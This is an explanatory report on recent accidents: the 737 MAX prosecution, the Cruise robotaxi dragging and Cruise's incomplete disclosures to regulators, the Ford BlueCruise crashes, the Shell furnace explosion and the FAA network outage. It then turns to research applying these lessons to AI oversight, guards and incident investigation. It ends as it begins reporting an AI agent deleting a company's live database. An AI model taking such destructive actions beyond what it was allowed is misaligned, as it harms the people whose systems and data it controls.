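In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to defer the prosecution. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, of fraud charges over what he had told the FAA and airlines.

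The U.S. Department of Justice found in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the court rejected the deal that December, according to the timeline in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures.

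A federal judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He found the objecting families' arguments compelling but said case law prevented him from blocking the dismissal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, leaving it with no further punishment, which was a reasonable fear after Forkner's acquittal. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the agreement, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*.

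On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit refused to revive the case in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. They also held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement, and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. Chiem's *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (2026) reported in April that the families had asked the full court to review the decision. The court declined, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

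Even a trial might have revealed little about the engineering, because the charge concerned what two employees had told the FAA group that decided on pilot training, not the choice of a single sensor or the simulator tests. The Fifth Circuit wrote that pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS caused the crashes. That explanation fits the charge, but it leaves out the false sensor readings and the software's power to act on them. It also fits the Ethiopian 302 crash poorly, because Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by then.

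Payments from a $444.5 million fund for the victims' families were due to begin in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). The money comes from the 2025 agreement and is separate from a $500 million fund set up in 2021. Each of the 346 estates receives an equal share, about $1.28 million. Families have also sued Boeing, and in one case a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on Ethiopian 302 (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

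## Hands-free and driverless cars after Tempe, 2023 to 2026

Boeing needed the FAA's approval for MCAS, though the FAA knew little about it. No federal standard set a minimum performance for automatic braking when Ford built the two cars that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024. Ford's engineers had access to the NTSB's findings on the Uber crash, published in 2019. In the Ford crashes, as in Tempe, engineers had restricted the automatic braking to avoid false alarms, and the person behind the wheel was not watching the road. A driverless taxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023 failed in a different way.

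### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, controlled by General Motors (GM), ran the taxi service. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, one of its cars and a human-driven Nissan crossed Market Street side by side while a pedestrian crossed ahead of them against the signal. She had left the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped, then drove forward with her underneath.

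Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the car's data and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's report blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Its own figures are more hopeful. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and the Cruise car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. That left

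2.9 − 0.78 = about 2.1 seconds

in which to react. Drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, but a computer need not take so long. The software was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. However, it did not allow for that collision when planning its own path, and it began braking only 0.25 seconds before impact.

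After a collision, the software chose a response based on what the car had hit and where. It made an emergency stop if the collision was more serious and otherwise pulled over to the outermost lane, to get the car away from moving traffic. It inferred the point of impact from the object's last tracked position. But the woman was lying on the road, largely out of view of the lidars used for tracking, which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

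The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. Less than 0.1 seconds after stopping, the car set off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

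The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction and which triggered an immediate stop. This check was meant to find faults in the car, but it worked here because it did not depend on locating the woman.

Uber's software had failed partly because it kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. Cruise's software also lost its classification of the pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the impact, because the software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a pedestrian. Both cars had a more general weakness because several responses relied on one estimate of where a person was. Exponent noted that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise had remote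 staff who could see the car's surroundings, but the car moved off less than two seconds after the impact, which gave them almost no time to intervene.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in Cruise's company chat that after the impact the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later that day. Some of them were at the meetings, but nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

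According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise employees had planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The plan relied on the video link alone to show officials the most important fact, the dragging, when one spoken sentence would have been enough. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without trouble and discussed the dragging, and NHTSA received a copy within hours of its meeting.

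Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with press reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. Overnight, before learning that the car had dragged the woman, staff had drafted a statement for journalists saying it had stopped immediately after hitting her. The company did not correct the public account after it learned about the dragging. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had also told some regulators early on only that the car stopped.

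Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. That conclusion needs some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and GM, it did not interview any regulators, and a forensic check could not establish which video the DMV had seen. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report contains long quotations from Cruise's internal discussions but nothing about GM's.

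In a safety analysis of the crash, Koopman (2024) notes that much of the report concerns who knew what and who told whom. Neither firm examined Cruise's safety culture, so their findings cannot show whether the company's plans to expand, which made its executives anxious about the press, also affected the engineering.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said this was partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. Because California required permits, which Arizona had not at the time of the Tempe crash, the DMV could quickly take Cruise's driverless cars off the road, but officials still relied on the company to tell them what had happened.

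### Two Fords that did not brake

Ford's BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed. On certain mapped highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which a Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
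|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
| Obstacle | Honda stopped in the centre lane | Hyundai stopped behind a disabled Toyota |
| Deaths | Honda's driver | Drivers of both stopped cars |
| Ford driver | Looking mostly at the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone |
| Ford's assessment of the driver | Attentive | Attentive |
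| Braking before impact | None | None |

Ford's automatic emergency braking (AEB) combined data from radars and a forward-facing camera. Adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that manages speed, used the same sensors to find vehicles ahead. The Fords' AEB was on, but neither system could respond to anything those sensors missed. In Tempe, Volvo's AEB had its own radar and camera but was off.

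Stationary vehicles are difficult for such systems because radar also picks up reflections from signs and bridges. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle at speeds above 65 mph unless the sensors had previously detected it moving. The company explained that false detections are more likely at long range and that unnecessary braking could endanger the traffic behind. Uber had given much the same reason for its one-second delay.

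AEB had no such cut-off, but it required the highest score on a confidence scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia the sensors registered the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, with a score of 0. Even if full braking of 9.8 m/s² had begun at that instant, it would have reduced the speed by only

9.8 × 0.4 = 3.9 metres per second, or about 9 mph

The car requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to act. Nobody knows what the San Antonio car detected, because the module that should have recorded it saved no data from the crash.

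Ford told the NTSB that, at highway speed at night, it would not expect current systems using radar and cameras to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence to brake. The NTSB agreed that preventing either crash was probably beyond the system's abilities. When Ford built these cars, American tests of AEB against a stopped vehicle went no higher than 25 mph, and European ones reached about 50 mph. These limits are a reasonable defence of the brakes, but not of letting people drive hands-free at up to 80 mph. Ford warned in the owner's manual that the brakes might work less well at night, but did not mention that the cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

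In Philadelphia, excessive speed weakened three safeguards. The car was traveling above the cruise control's cut-off speed and well above any speed at which the AEB had been tested. Speeding also reduced the time in which the driver could have seen the Hyundai to about 5 seconds, from 7.9 at the speed limit. Ford offered a feature that adjusted the car's speed to the limit, but BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers could set the feature to allow 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB listed Ford's poor integration of this feature as a contributing factor in Philadelphia. In San Antonio, it listed the failure of the automation and AEB to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. As in Tempe, it put the driver's failure to respond first in both probable causes.

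Drivers could also use BlueCruise with AEB switched off. AEB was on in both crashes, according to the cars' records, but the NTSB still asked Ford to require it whenever BlueCruise is in use, because a driver relying on automation may be paying less attention.

### How distracted drivers passed as attentive

A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes, and the car gave an alert after five seconds of looking away from the road. But the timer restarted whenever the camera detected a glance ahead, even one of 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 would never get an alert, despite looking away for

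4.9 / (4.9 + 0.2) = 96 per cent of the time

The San Antonio driver followed a milder version of this pattern in the last five seconds before the crash. He looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and back at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the screen was within the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to carmakers designing such devices. He had also received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds.

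Euro NCAP uses a stricter standard. To earn its top rating, a car must warn drivers who look away for more than three seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver's brief glances would not have reset it, so he might have had another warning in the last few seconds before the crash, though it is uncertain whether he would have reacted in time.

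In Philadelphia the camera recorded the driver looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. A still image showed her holding a dark object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen every time, because the camera faced the driver and did not capture what lay between the wheel and the road.

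The NTSB could not examine her phone, so the evidence that she was using it is indirect. She had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. Ford's system was not designed to detect impairment. A better camera might have prompted her to look up, but it would not have made her fit to drive.

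Ford's camera was still an improvement on the method used in the Teslas that the NTSB had investigated after fatal crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Mountain View, California, in 2018. Those cars used the driver's pressure on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. The Williston car detected pressure for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of automated driving. The NTSB found that drivers had relied too much on the automation in both crashes and in two other Tesla crashes, in Culver City, California, and Delray Beach, Florida.

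Such lapses would be easier to accept if hands-free driving prevented other crashes. The NTSB cites IIHS research that compared cars offering partial automation with similar cars that had only collision warnings, AEB and similar aids, and found no further reduction in crashes. But the research covered models from 2013 to 2019, so it does not directly measure BlueCruise.

### What changed and what did not

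Ford had adopted some of the measures that followed the Uber and Tesla crashes. It monitored drivers with a camera, restricted hands-free driving to suitable highways and left automatic emergency braking (AEB) on unless the driver disabled it. A federal rule issued in 2024 will require AEB on most new cars from September 2029. The system must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least activate at speeds up to 90 mph. The rule does not specify how much a car must slow from 74 mph, the San Antonio car's speed, but the NTSB calculated that braking early enough to stop from 62 mph would have slowed that car to about 39 mph.

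Progress on driver monitoring was slower. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International, an engineering standards body, to work together on performance standards for driver monitoring systems. SAE never formally responded, and NHTSA was still doing research when the NTSB reported in March 2026. The NTSB then asked NHTSA to require systems that add up a driver's glances away from the road and can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The European Union had already made distraction warnings compulsory on new models in 2024 and extended the rule to all new cars from July 2026.

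Regulators also lack reliable figures on how often partial automation is involved in crashes. NHTSA's 2021 reporting order covers the serious ones, but a company can report only those it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Its cars did not automatically send the company an alert when an airbag went off. Tesla, whose cars send back more data, had filed 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85 per cent of the total. The NTSB thought that other companies' crashes were probably underreported, so regulators cannot use these figures to determine whose system is safest.

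In 2017 the NTSB asked for rules on what automated cars must record. NHTSA planned to consider such a rule but dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed its requests as unmet and issued a new one. Without Ford's voluntary help, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash.

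## A chemical plant explosion and a nationwide air traffic stoppage, 2025 and 2026

In the Ford crashes, the driver was the only safeguard that did not depend on the car's sensors. At Shell's ethylene plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, every safeguard against one kind of furnace explosion consisted of people following instructions. Shell relied on eleven of these safeguards, and all eleven failed on 4 June 2025. On 13 November 2026, a fault disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, and the agency stopped departures across the United States. The FAA traced the fault to two sites in Texas and Arkansas.

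### Two valves on one screen

The Monaca plant turns ethane into ethylene in seven furnaces. Each furnace sends its hot product, called cracked gas, to a quench tower. The reaction also leaves solid carbon, or coke, which collects in a large vertical pipe called a coke trap. Shell had not cleaned the traps since the plant opened in 2022, and in April 2025 it decided to clean all seven, according to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026). Workers finished cleaning the Furnace 5 trap on 3 June, when four other furnaces were already making gas again.

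To isolate Furnace 5 for the cleaning, Shell had closed two motor-operated valves in series on the line to the quench tower. Either valve alone could keep the tower's gas out of the furnace. If both were open, gas could flow backwards into the firebox, where pilot flames were burning.

On 4 June a process control engineer set out to open the tower-side valve while keeping the furnace-side valve closed. gHale's *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (2026), an account of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigation, reports that the engineer had limited knowledge of the process and had never done this task before. Three valves appeared on the same screen, with tags that differed only in the last digit. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), a blog's summary of the CSB report, the tags ended in 511, 512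 and 513, with the furnace-side valve near the top of the screen and the tower-side valve near the bottom. When the engineer switched the system into debug mode, the screen refreshed and jumped back to the top, and the engineer sent the open command to the wrong valve.

That mistake alone let no gas through, because the tower-side valve was still closed. An alarm came on as the furnace-side valve began to move, but its description was almost the same as the one operators expected to see for the other valve. The alarm was correct, but it looked like confirmation that the work was going to plan. Operators knew that a valve was supposed to be opening, so they acknowledged the alarm and took no action. The intended valve then opened as well, as the engineer had originally planned. This would have been harmless if the first step had been right, but now it completed the path for the gas.

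About six minutes after the mistaken command, the gas reached the pilot flames and exploded, rupturing a wall of the firebox. By then 641 pounds (291 kg) of gas had built up, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards* (2026). Fifteen workers evacuated, and rescuers freed a contractor from a lift next to the furnace. Nobody was hurt, but Shell put the damage at $95 million.

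### Why eleven procedures can amount to one

The CSB found that all eleven of Shell's safeguards were administrative controls, which work only if managers and workers know the company's policies and follow them. It also found that employees "had not been adequately trained prior to this incident" and did not know the safety protocols for the operation, according to *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell’s ethane cracker* (Frazier, 2026). People who do not know the rules for a job are likely to break several at once.

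Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of the eleven controls fails on one job in 10, independently of the others. The chance that they all fail on the same job is

(1/10)¹¹ = 1 in 100 billion

Now suppose that one job in 20 goes to people who do not know the rules, and that none of the eleven controls works on such a job. The chance that all eleven fail is then about 1 in 20, and a twelfth procedure would leave it there. An interlock that failed once in 100 demands, but did not depend on what anyone knew, would reduce the figure to

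1/20 × 1/100 = 1 in 2,000

The total of eleven is also partly a matter of bookkeeping, since Shell could have reached twelve by splitting one procedure in two.

Shell's real controls were probably not as closely linked as this. An operator who knew nothing of the protocols could still have read the last digit of the alarm and stopped the work. But some protection was already missing before the engineer touched the screen. Shell's earlier hazard analysis had relied on operators to guard against such an explosion by responding to a high-methane alarm and following a startup procedure. Bureaucracy Times reports that the alarm was suppressed that day and that staff were not using the procedure.

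Shell did not classify reopening the valves as a startup, so it had not kept people away from the furnace. That decision may also explain why nobody was using the startup procedure, in which case it removed two safeguards.

### The interlocks that Shell did not apply

Selas Linde North America, which licensed the furnace technology to Shell, had included engineered protection against backflow in its design. Bureaucracy Times describes two interlocks. One used keys that had to be turned in sequence, to prevent anyone from opening the wrong valve. The other was designed to close the furnace-side valve automatically when it detected conditions associated with backflow. Neither covered a furnace isolated by two closed valves. Shell had a local control panel that could have protected a furnace in that state, but had not set it up for reopening the valves.

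Shell had considered adding engineered controls. Its hazard analysts knew that backflow could kill people, but judged that the controls would be "grossly disproportional to the risk reduction". Companies have to weigh controls against the risk they would remove, because no company can install every device that might help. Interlocks also need maintenance and can stop a plant unnecessarily. But that judgment depends on how much risk the analysts think the existing safeguards have already removed.

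Suppose that they expected the methane alarm and the startup procedure each to stop nine backflows in ten, independently. They would calculate that only

1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 100

backflows would get past both. With neither working, all of them would, and an interlock would prevent 100 times as many explosions as the analysts had assumed. These figures are invented, and one explosion cannot prove that Shell's judgement was unreasonable when its analysts made it. They could, however, have asked whether the two safeguards would be in use every time someone reopened the valves.

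Experience seemed to support Shell. Its staff had isolated furnaces in essentially this way and returned them to service 19 times without an explosion. But if the operation had a 1 in 20 chance of causing one, the chance of 19 successes in a row would still be

(19/20)¹⁹ = 0.38, or 38 per cent

Nineteen successes are therefore consistent with a level of danger that no plant would knowingly accept. This engineer had also never performed the task, so all nineteen successes were other people's.

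After the explosion, Shell wrote a step-by-step procedure and let operators move the valves from the local panel, so that a control engineer no longer has to override the safety system. New logic also keeps the tower-side valve closed if someone has opened the furnace-side valve by mistake. This logic would probably have prevented the explosion even if the engineer, the operators and the alarm had all failed as they did in June.

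The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, issued three citations and proposed a penalty of $26,480. In *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026), the CSB asks Shell to find every hazard in the cracking unit that only administrative controls address. Where such a hazard could cause a death, a serious injury or major damage, the CSB says Shell should redesign the process or add an engineered control. After a fatal explosion at a Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, the CSB (2016) had already urged companies to choose safeguards by the "hierarchy of controls", which ranks removing a hazard first, engineered devices next and procedures below both.

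### How two sites disrupted 17 control centres

The FAA's en route centres direct aircraft between airports, each across tens of thousands of square miles. Dividing the country into 22 areas should help to confine a local fault, although the centres are not backups for one another. On 13 November 2026 the division did not confine a fault, because the centres depended on one communications network, which the contractor L3Harris runs for the FAA.

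Routers on this network carry controllers' voices to the antennas that transmit them to aircraft, and carry pilots' replies back (CP24, *Cause of U.S. flight systems failure identified, contractor says*, 2026). At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radio communications and radar feeds became unstable at 17 centres. According to the FAA, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilised its ageing equipment (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026).

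A connection attempt takes up some of a router's capacity even if it fails. Suppose that an old router can deal with 150 attempts a second and receives 200. The backlog after one minute is

(200 − 150) × 60 = 3,000 attempts

and it keeps growing. If radio and radar data have to wait in the same queue, they arrive late or not at all, although nothing is wrong with the radios, the radars or the cables.

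The FAA's early findings, as Hanson reports, pointed to a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris was installing a new router, and a site with radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked both sites. That is good evidence that the flood came from one or both of them, but it does not show what started the flood.

L3Harris (2026) said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre on one telephone circuit had made the problem worse, setting off a "flooding" of messages that overwhelmed the network. Network engineers also use "flooding" for a method in which each router passes a message on to all its neighbours. If that happened here, it would explain how the fault spread so far, but L3Harris did not say why the flood reached centres across the country or why five of the 22 escaped it.

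It also did not describe any backup or explain why none contained the fault. A second cable protects a centre if a digger cuts the first, but if both cables join the same network, the flood can arrive through either. A spare router on the same network is exposed in the same way. Only a connection that the flooded routers could not reach, or a limit on what each site could send, would have been independent of this fault.

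The FAA's one working safeguard was to keep aircraft on the ground, since parked airliners do not need controllers to separate them from other traffic. The FAA said it had ordered the stop "out of an abundance of caution". Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., after the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, although the FAA cautioned that the stop had not directly caused every cancellation.

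### What remains in dispute

There is no serious dispute about when the failure happened, how many centres it affected or what effect blocking the two sites had, and the FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. The companies disagree about the router. The FAA said the flooding began in Juniper routers. Their maker replied that the device had "functioned as it was configured by the installer", which would put the fault with L3Harris. L3Harris described a mismatch between products and asked the manufacturer to change its software, which would make the manufacturer responsible for at least part of the remedy.

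Each company has an interest in its own version, but both versions could be true. Two routers can each work as specified and still fail when connected, and a different configuration might have prevented the failure. Engineers could test this by connecting the same two models in a laboratory, reproducing the flood and then changing one setting at a time. L3Harris said that years of analysis and testing had not revealed the incompatibility, but did not say whether those tests had included this combination of routers on a fibre circuit.

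The FAA had not independently confirmed L3Harris's explanation when the company published it. An unnamed source had told The Washington Post that investigators had made no final determination, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, then appeared before Congress in the first week of December. Werner's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* (2026) reports that their hearings brought out further details of the upgrade at the El Dorado site, which it calls a minor facility.

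Duffy had earlier criticised L3Harris for taking too long to find and contain the problem. L3Harris has since promised to invest in better monitoring, which suggests that the criticism had some force. Faster detection would have shortened the stoppage but might not have prevented it. Bedford said that he took full responsibility, which was fair for the head of the agency that depended on the network. In 2009 an outage delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, one of the companies that later formed L3Harris. The FAA therefore had reason to know how far a problem with one router could spread, though the 2009 outage does not show that anyone misconfigured a router in 2026.

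The FAA has stopped installing new Juniper routers and switched off the function involved on more than 60 others. These steps address the trigger investigators have found, as the change to Ariane 5's alignment function did. Shell's new valve logic goes further because it blocks the dangerous combination whatever caused the wrong command. An equivalent limit on the FAA's network would cut off any site sending too many messages, even if nobody yet knew why.

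## What researchers have drawn from these accidents for AI systems, 2021 to 2026

Shell and the FAA each discovered a weakness when their own equipment failed. Since 2021, several researchers have asked whether developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could learn from other industries' accidents before they have worse ones of their own. The Uber crash is the most directly relevant case, because the software that failed was an AI system. The 737 MAX had no AI, but writers on the subject often cite it because its pilots had to correct software that nobody had told them about.

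### Macrae's analysis of the Uber crash

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae analysed 48 public documents about the Uber crash: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. Macrae, who studies risk at Nottingham University Business School, labelled every relevant factor in each document, merged the labels into broader patterns and compared these with existing theories of accidents. This produced 24 patterns in five groups.

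| Source of risk | What it explains | Example at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How one failure spreads to other parts | Misclassifying Herzberg upset the prediction of her path, which delayed braking |
| Organisational | Why nobody caught the errors | No routine check on whether operators were watching the road |
| Technological | What the equipment could not do | No hard braking once a crash was unavoidable |
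| Epistemic | What the company failed to learn about its own system | Staff reportedly took days to review serious near misses |
| Cultural | Which results people valued and which warnings they discounted | A reported focus on the number of miles driven |

The groups overlap. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking appears under three of them, so the number of patterns is a poor guide to the number of causes. With 24 patterns to choose from, an investigator could probably also find several at a company that never had a serious crash. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on one accident and on some disputed press reports.

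Its most useful contribution is to connect failures that the NTSB listed separately. Press reports cited by Macrae link the move from two operators to one, in October 2017, to Uber's wish to drive more miles. According to the same reports, Uber set a target in November of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and restricted emergency braking a few days later. If the reports are right, the wish to show progress weakened both the automatic braking and the human fallback within weeks. Uber told investigators that it delayed braking because of false alarms. The two explanations are compatible, since braking for a false alarm would have made the ride uncomfortable.

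Macrae concludes that a company should run an AI system no faster than it can study what goes wrong. Days before the crash, a manager warned Uber that its fleet was producing more incidents than staff could review.

### Accident investigators for AI

In an earlier essay, *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (2021), Macrae contrasted two ways of responding when AI fails. In the film *Blade Runner*, agents hunt down and destroy rogue androids. "Tin kickers", slang for air crash investigators, pick through wreckage to learn why a whole system failed, not to assign blame. Macrae thought the response to AI failures already looked too much like the film, because individual operators were blamed when complex systems failed.

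Macrae's 2022 article proposes that AI systems carry event recorders, like an aircraft's, and that companies share safety data that nobody could use to punish those who supplied it. Expert investigators, independent of any process that assigns liability, would examine everything from the model's design to the company's culture. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems in use, also favours aviation's separation of operators, regulators and investigators. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

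AI does not yet have an accident investigation system comparable to aviation's. Volunteers and researchers run public databases of AI incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that these have no investigators like aviation's. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that companies contribute voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive records, such as the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

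One objection to independent investigators is that they may be ignored. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them, and Macrae notes that Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations it received after a fatal crash in 2016. A more basic objection is that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from or too obscure to learn from. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection, though it also supports creating a body like the NTSB. The 2026 paper's concern is a reason to investigate small incidents early, and Macrae's proposal includes near misses.

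### What engineers demand of a critical system

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked for decades on assurance, the evidence and argument that justify trusting a system. Their 2024 paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describes how engineers build systems such as aircraft flight controls. Engineers start with the environment the system will work in and what it must do there. Then they look for ways it could cause harm, write safety requirements to prevent that harm, and check that the requirements cover every hazard. They specify how the system will work, build it, and verify that it meets the specification. Finally, they set out the whole argument in an assurance case, which others can challenge.

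According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that it matched its specification. They trace the accidents to requirements that missed a hazard, and call MCAS a "typical (but egregious)" example because nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The 737 MAX broadly supports their point. Boeing's verification tests did miss the fault that kept the AOA DISAGREE alert from appearing, but that fault did not set off MCAS.

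AI makes it harder both to verify a system and to list its hazards. Engineers verify ordinary software by understanding how it works, but a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, and nobody understands it in the same detail. The developer of a general-purpose model also cannot list the hazards, because they do not know whether a customer will use it to draft letters or to run a chemical plant.

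Developers therefore rely on tests from outside, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby say that this gives very low confidence compared with what a critical system needs. For the most dangerous failures, aviation allows about one in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. With 1,000 copies running day and night, that would take

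3,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 8,766) = about 342 years

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the AI with other protection. One kind is a guard, a simple and thoroughly checked device that detects danger and intervenes. It needs little information about the system it protects, just as a reactor's protection system can rely on a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow. The other kind is a second component, developed independently, whose results engineers compare with the first. They think this second component probably improves safety a good deal, but they warn that engineers "cannot simply assume that failures are independent" and can rarely measure the benefit. The company and national safety plans they examined relied on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse, and none mentioned either kind of protection.

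A guard works best where danger is easy to define. A rule that recognises bad medical advice is much harder to write than one that detects when a reactor has exceeded its maximum safe temperature. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their method is difficult to apply to general-purpose models and suggest working through representative uses in detail. That would help a hospital or a chemical plant more than the developer of a model that is open to anyone for any purpose.

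### Other uses of the 737 MAX and Challenger

*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) draws a less convincing lesson when it criticises MCAS for following fixed rules instead of learning from feedback. MCAS received false data from a single sensor, and a learning system relying on the same sensor could have been wrong too. The 2020 redesign worked by adding more fixed rules. The study argues more convincingly that designers should make automation predictable to the people who supervise it.

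*Harness as an Asset* (2026) cites Challenger and the 737 MAX to argue for fixed checks around a language model, the kind of AI that generates text and code. If a manager asks the system to skip a safety warning to meet a deadline, the system refuses until the team makes a formal decision, which the system records with the time. This would make it harder to make an exception quietly. But NASA had a formal launch constraint on Challenger's booster joint, and a manager formally waived it for flight after flight, so a record helps only if someone with the power to refuse reads it.

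*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) pairs the 737 MAX with a financial accident. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, a reused setting activated an old function that was no longer needed, like the one kept on Ariane 5. The system bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Staff had not acted on 97 automated alerts before the market opened. The lessons for AI are ordinary precautions, such as removing dead code, checking every server and being able to reverse a change automatically.

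### Two deleted databases

An AI agent is a model that can act, for example by running commands on a computer. On 26 February 2026, an agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

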